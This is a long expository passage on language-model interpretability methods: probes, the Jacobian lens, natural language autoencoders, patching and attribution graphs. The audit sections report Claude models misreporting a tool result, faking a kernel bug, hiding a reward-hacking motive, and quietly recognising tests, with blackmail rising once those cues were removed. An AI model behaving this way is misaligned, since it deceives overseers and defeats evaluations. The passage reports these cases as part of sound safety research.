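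Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 per cent depends instead on the Jacobian lens, a fixed map from internal vectors to words in the vocabulary, which they used to read the neurons' output vectors. They could have missed a second concept if the lens rendered it badly or if no single word expressed it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy measurements distort the average from which the lens is built, and that a corrected version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Repeating the count with that version would show how much the figure depends on the lens. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, so their case doesn't rest on the lens alone.

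Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability products, which customers are more likely to buy if they believe that models are understandable. It is less clear that the company gains from favouring neurons in particular. A page about Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, credits his team with having "successfully disentangled" superposition, the problem that Cammarata now says was mostly a misreading. Any bias is therefore more likely to be towards optimism about interpretability in general. Since the Qwen models are open, outsiders can check the measurements, as inneratom-ai has begun to do. Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford, reached their result independently of Goodfire.

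### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

If most neurons each serve a single function, researchers will have units that the model itself computes with. They won't need to train an autoencoder to find them, so there will be no reconstruction error. Two teams studying the same model will also start from the same list of units, which two autoencoders cannot guarantee. The weights specify exactly what each neuron reads from the residual stream and what it adds to it.

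Superposition would not disappear, however. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons writing to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons for every dimension. Their output vectors cannot all be at right angles, so even perfectly clean neurons may interfere when their outputs are added. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compressed features in the residual stream and little or no superposition in the neurons. She argues that compression in both places would create too much noise, and that the stream needs compression more. Attention heads also read from the stream, and labels for neurons don't explain which of its contents a head will match or copy.

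Labelling a model's parts also does not explain how they work together. Each transistor in the 6502 chip is a switch whose function is easy to state, but Jonas and Kording's methods did not reveal how the chip computes. The Dallas question is one short sentence, yet a person still had to choose 23 of 257 neurons to give a readable account of it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a human to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those involved represent something related to the fact.

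Readable neurons may not be the best tool for every purpose either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found something similar for autoencoders. The neuron result suggests that some of a model's information about harmful requests is spread across many neurons, so a search for one neuron labelled "harmful request" could find nothing even in a model that recognises such requests well.

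## Reading internal states with probes, lenses and text descriptions

Probes are the classifiers that detected harmful text better than neurons or autoencoder features. Each probe predicts one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Lenses and natural language autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a property first. A lens turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder describes the vector in sentences.

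### Probes and control tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B represents the difference between a right turn and a right answer. They collect a few thousand sentences containing "right", label each one by the word's meaning, run the model on them, and save the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at that word in one layer. The simplest probe then computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

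where *h* is the saved vector. Gradient descent adjusts the 4,096 weights in *w* and the offset *b* until *p* is close to 1 for directions and close to 0 for everything else. The researcher then tries the probe on new sentences. If it does much better than chance, the vector contains information about the word's meaning.

A probe needs to be tested on new sentences because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand examples, including a random one. New sentences are not always enough, because if the same words appear in training and testing, the probe may have memorised a label for each word.

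John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For a control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have represented labels made up after it was trained, so a probe could do well only by learning them itself.

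A probe with one hidden layer of neurons was right 97.3 per cent of the time on the real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A linear probe, like the one in the formula, scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real parts of speech, but the linear one had a selectivity of 26 points and the other only 4.5, so the linear probe's success is much stronger evidence about ELMo.

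Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, as with the 6502 transistors that tracked pixel brightness. A probe also tests only for information that someone thought to look for.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no labelled examples. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's last matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top tokens serve as a description of the vector. The method works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers the top tokens are often meaningless fragments, possibly because those layers store the same information in other directions.

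Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, and the last matrix maps the first to "spider" and the second to "chair". If a middle layer stores the spider in the second entry and later layers move it to the first, the logit lens will show "chair" at the middle layer. A lens has to account for the move to show "spider".

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this by measuring slopes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with the residual stream at one layer and one position. For each of its entries, they compute how much every entry of the final residual stream would change, at that position and all later ones, if the first entry changed by a tiny amount. These slopes form a matrix called a Jacobian. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B it would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about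 17 million. They then average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's original training data:

*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all prompts, all positions *t* and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

readout(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*J* *h*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and *z*(*t*′) is the final residual stream. *U* is the model's last matrix, and norm is a rescaling step that the model always applies before *U*. Each layer has its own *J*, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any text.

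Averaging across texts separates a concept from how the model uses it in a particular sentence. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the spider direction makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't affect "8" this way, but it does tend to make the word "spider" more likely at some point, so the effect on "spider" remains after averaging.

A lens that predicts a model's output well can still be worse at showing the steps that lead to it. The tuned lens trains a map at each layer to match the model's final output, and it predicts the next token better than the other two lenses. The Jacobian lens predicts it worst through most of the network. But on a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars",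 then "red". The tuned lens has learned to predict the answer early, a fault much like the one that control tasks expose in probes. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate steps most reliably on each of six sets of prompts where those steps were known.

Outside attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports that several experiments replicated on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about GPT-2, reports a failure. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the author increased the number of texts from 30 to 150. The Jacobian lens predicts answers badly in Claude too, so that result alone is unsurprising, but it also did worse on the task where,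 according to the theory behind it, it should do better. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the structure they found in large ones.

### A small set of reportable concepts

Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to argue that a language model keeps a small set of concepts in a form that it can report and reason with, on top of much more processing that it cannot report. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

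The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model output that token. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that can be rebuilt from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the readout contained "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction and left everything else unchanged, the model said "Rugby".

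A lens built from effects on output words should pass this test. A harder test is whether its directions matter for intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output. In the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

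They also tested whether the same concept stored outside J-space would work as well. They found a direction for each concept by averaging activations from prompts about it, without using the lens, and split each direction into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the reporting experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions.

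| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: the new item reached the top five answers | Two-step questions: the answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Directions taken straight from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. The remainder had some effect on the answers, but almost all of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that a small part of the activation accounts for most of its effect on the answers in these tasks.

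The two-step result might also arise because the direction for France partly contains the direction for Paris, so that swapping France for another country directly swaps in another capital. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the final answers too. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model reached the intermediate step before the answer. The outside reviewer accepts this argument but found that the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts in Qwen.

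One of the swaps is evidence that language models can plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had been choosing earlier words to suit a later one.

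Some of the readable concepts are assessments nobody asked for. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said that the pain "is gone", the readout at the word "is" contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was 1,000 mg, it contained "safely" and "safe". The readout from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

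### Present in the readout but unused

A concept can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often for every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was nearly the same in all the passages they tried, though there were only eight.

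The model can also use information in a form that the lens does not show, as it did with line length. When it continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke them. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

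To find out what J-space does in general, the researchers suppressed it. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except any for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarising, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On school mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model could write out its working, which fits the idea that written reasoning can replace intermediate steps held in the activations.

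Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that survive suppression "automatic" and the others "flexible". This partly relabels the result, since they suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that survives suppression. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. The finding that only some tasks survive doesn't depend on the labels.

Suppression also changed how the models wrote about experience. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models normally used words about thinking and feeling. When the early part of J-space was suppressed, their accounts became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when they described someone else waiting by the phone for bad news. Suppression therefore affects writing about experience in general, and the result doesn't show that the models' normal accounts of themselves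 are accurate.

The readable set is small. About 25 lens directions were active above chance at a typical position, and together they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the readout at any point contained only about six of the words read so far, and the readout from any single layer contained only one or two.

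### What the Jacobian lens misses

Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the lens causes at least part of the noise. The post's version of the lens changes how errors spread when the slopes are computed. It gives clearer readouts in early layers and detects some relevant concepts that the original misses entirely.

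The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The reviewer's team found that this limit depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readouts when the model read a line that might be prose or verse. Claude may represent something similar without a token for it.

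A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" fits the thought that spiders have eight legs, but it also fits several others. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. The lens also seems unable to read most of what the model represents. When the researchers applied it to a dictionary of a million autoencoder features, at most about 15 per cent gave a sharp readout, not counting those tied to the next output word. Many of the others tracked things like the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range.

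The J++ lens, the corrected version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey published in October 2026, reduces the noise. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the old lens. It does not address concepts that no single token expresses.

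The reviewer considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested that view on a Qwen model trained to follow hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that weighs the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens was better.

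### Describing activations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around the limit of single words by training one language model to describe the activations of another. The method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two further copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

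‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

where *V*(*h*) is the description and *R* turns it back into a vector. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This objective does not reward truth. A false sentence does not lower the score if the reconstructor ignores it, and a private code could score as well as English. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary texts. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text, a prompt they say "deliberately leads the witness". The finished descriptions read like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the verbaliser was first trained to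 imitate such accounts.

After this first stage, reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, which rose to 60 to 80 per cent after reinforcement learning. As with sparse autoencoders, a reconstruction can score well and still omit something important. In the Jacobian lens experiments, a component that accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance determined what the model reported.

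Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions more directly in five settings where they knew some of the information that an activation should contain. Scores improved during training in all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy was already 83 per cent before the verbaliser was rewarded for reconstruction, and training raised it to 86 per cent. To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, they also paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

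The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a prompt that consisted of one line about someone grabbing a carrot, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. For a text that mentions a royal dynasty, it might name a king the text doesn't mention. False statements about the text were common, and further training didn't make them less common. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside critique, says that Anthropic found most claims in the descriptions implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, more mildly, that most claims are at least loosely related to the text, and that claims about its general theme are right more often than claims about details.

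Two signs suggest that a claim in a text description is true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them hurt reconstruction more. The second sign is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Both were observed for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

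Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. In one experiment, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so the result is better evidence than a word swap that only makes the model more likely to output the new word. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

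### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about late-night despair and drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely any other.

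This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found it. Someone had translated the prompts in some examples into English but left the answers in the original language. This is the best-supported finding of the audit, because the training data exist independently of any readout. The claim that the model represented Russian from the start of the message is less certain. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which shows that it didn't need that cue but not where in the message it first represented Russian. Gurnee and colleagues examined the same transcript with the Jacobian lens and found no Russian-specific words before "vodka".

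In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, showed the same thing. References to deception appeared only where the model misreported the result, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

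A Jacobian lens readout could easily have led someone to the wrong conclusion in a similar scenario, where "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that searched readouts for suspicious words would have flagged the model, even though by their account the word only reflected its understanding of the instructions.

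Sometimes the readout and the behaviour agree. In one session from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. It failed, inserted a bug and decided to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The transcript confirms that the bug was fake, but there is no comparable evidence for "panic", which could name an emotional state or just be a word that suits the situation.

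Anthropic has also tested whether natural language autoencoders help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the autoencoders' descriptions but without the training data found the motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. Success also depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

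### Unspoken recognition of being tested

An audit is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 did not write this but its activations suggested that it suspected a test. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a text description of the activations at each token, and counted the transcript if any description referred to being tested.

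By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. Anthropic reports a rate of under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. The rate was above 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

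These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If descriptions were independent, a transcript in which only 0.6 per cent of tokens produced such a description would have a 26 per cent chance of being counted. The measure can also miss cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

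They could not check the measure against the model's actual beliefs, so they checked whether it changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote test questions to sound like messages from real users, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

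The Jacobian lens gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues scored positions by how strongly the readout favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. A position that the descriptions had flagged scored higher than one they had not flagged about 85 per cent of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but the reviewer points out that the two methods are not fully independent, because both depend on how the model's activations relate to words. The verbaliser is also a copy of Claude, so if an activation contains the format of a SWE-bench problem, the verbaliser might recognise the benchmark and mention a test even though the original model had not concluded that it was being tested.

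The most direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. The readout contained "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read the incriminating emails, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180.

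The reviewer is not fully convinced, because removing those directions may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "fictional", and a model that hasn't written down its suspicion may behave differently afterwards. In about 52 of the original runs the model never mentioned a test, and none of those involved blackmail either. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7 per cent, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be only about 2 per cent. This is partial evidence that removing the directions affected the model's recognition of the test, unless those 52 runs came mostly from versions of the scenario that rarely lead to blackmail. In 167 of the 180 altered runs the model still did not attempt blackmail, usually on the grounds that it would be wrong.

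## Changing internal states and tracing circuits

The evidence that the model uses "spider" came from replacing it with "ant" inside the model, which changed the answer. Finding "spider" in a readout would not have shown this on its own. In an intervention like this, researchers run the model on a prompt, change some activations partway through, let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the new output with the old one. They can combine many interventions to try to identify a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

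### Ablation, patching and steering

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has only memorised the answer. (Arora and colleagues later used the same question to study Llama's neurons.) Suppose a researcher has found a group of activations that seems to represent Texas.

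Ablation removes the group, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average over many texts. If "Austin" then becomes much less likely, the model was using the group. But the result depends on the substitute. Later layers may never receive a zero there in ordinary use, so the model could fail because the zero is unusual, not because the information about Texas is missing. An average is safer, but an average over questions about Texan cities would still contain that information.

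Activation patching copies the group's activations from another run. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", where the answer is "Sacramento", and inserts the saved activations into the Dallas run. If *m* is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", the size of the effect is

(*m*(patched) − *m*(Dallas)) / (*m*(Oakland) − *m*(Dallas))

If *m* is 4 for Dallas, −4 for Oakland and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.375, so the group accounts for three-eighths of the difference between the two prompts. The prompts differ only in the city, so patching does not change what they share, such as the fact that the question asks for a capital.

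Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction *d* to an activation *h*, giving *h* + α*d*. A negative α suppresses the direction. Anthropic used steering to make Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can make α as large as they like, so steering can show how a direction can affect the model without showing what it normally does.

Using only one type of intervention can give the wrong impression. Suppose a model has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one through a memorised link from "Dallas", and either is enough. Ablating one route leaves the answer unchanged, but patching that route into a run where neither works would fully restore the answer. If the model needs both routes, ablating either one destroys the answer, and patching in only one doesn't restore it.

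Even a clear result supports only the claim that the altered activations affect the tested behaviour on the tested prompts. In an example from the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features were active that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar output words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when they asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

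They also tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could predict which of several similar-looking features would change an answer. On their scale, 0 means Opus always ranked the right feature first, and a random order would average 0.5. Given examples of text that activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457. It improved to 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each one promotes. The test used only ten sets of features, but the first score suggests that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

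### The indirect-object circuit and self-repair

The best-known early circuit comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave an apple to" should be followed by "Mary", the indirect object. They patched activations between sentences with different names, working backwards from the output, and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

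Ablating the name-mover heads should have ruined the model's performance. Instead, its preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little until then began to copy the name. This is self-repair, and it means that

observed drop = direct contribution of the removed part − compensation by later parts

An attention head might add 3 to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". If a researcher ablates that head and later heads then add 2.8 more than before, the difference falls by only 0.2. The researcher would see the full drop of 3 by holding the later heads' outputs at their original values.

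OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage it to develop backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Nanda, Smith and colleagues list self-repair as one reason interventions do not give clean information about large models. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has a small role, but a large effect is still good evidence that it does something.

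### How an attribution graph works

Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads and leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained. That would be a serious omission for the Dallas question if those blocks supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Anthropic's attribution graphs concentrate on the feed-forward blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a substitute for them, a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding an activation it predicts what a block will add to the residual stream from what the block reads. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

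*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *D*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over all layers *k* ≤ *l*

Here *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) holds the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the predicted output of its feed-forward block. The matrices *W* and *D* are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

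Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model, but its errors accumulate from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement matched the original's next token on only half of the test prompts, although the test excluded prompts that were easy for the original.

Researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure the gap between each block's real output and the predicted one, and add the gap back in as an error node. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is not evidence that the two reach that output in the same way.

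Once attention is frozen, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of node *s* to node *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

If a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and its weight towards a Texas feature is 1.5, the graph has an arrow of strength 3 between them. The other nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the errors.

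Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. It typically removes nine-tenths of them while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds often remain. A researcher then labels features by reading texts that activate them, and groups related ones under names such as "Texas". Both steps take judgement. For example, one feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in the state, which has little to do with the question about Dallas.

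The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or inject groups of features in the original model, using labels and groups they fixed beforehand. Some of their choices make agreement with the graph easier to obtain. They hold activations at their altered values up to a certain layer, so any effect on features before that layer matches the graph automatically. They also usually try several layers and use the one that gives the largest effect. They give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which cannot match the graph automatically in this way.

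### Capitals, rhymes and sums

| Task | Change inside the model | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas features replaced with California features | Austin | Sacramento |
| Line that rhymes with "grab it" | "Rabbit" features suppressed at the line break | rabbit | habit |
| 36 + 59 | Features for a number ending in 6 suppressed | 95 | 98 |
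| 36 + 59 | Features for a number ending in 9 suppressed | 95 | 91 |
| Year in a journal citation | "6 + 9" feature replaced with "9 + 9" feature | 1995 | 1998 |

The graph for the Dallas question has a path from Dallas to Texas and another from the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital, and the two meet at features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. The swap with California is the best evidence for an intermediate step, because neither California nor Sacramento appears in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

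For the poem, Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed that word too. Steering towards "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break.

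They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. This supports planning because "rabbit" was already active at the line break without injection, and removing it changed both the ending and an earlier word in the line. The injection result alone would show only that a strong intervention at the line break can determine the ending. The Jacobian lens later gave similar evidence for Sonnet 4.5 without a replacement model. In Haiku, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word.

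To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one pathway to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to work out the last digit. The second pathway uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95. This method is neither a table of every sum nor the procedure taught in school.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. Before JumpReLU, the input to a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a sum, *f*(first number) + *g*(second number), and for any *f* and *g*

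[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, so the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The features for pairs of digits provide the intermediate step.

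The tests support the separation between size and last digit more strongly than they support the details. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should therefore have given 92, but the answer was 91. The journal citation is a more impressive test because it contains no explicit addition. The model was predicting the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, and the "6 + 9" feature was active. Replacing it with the "9 + 9" feature changed the last digit from 5 to 8, as arithmetic predicts.

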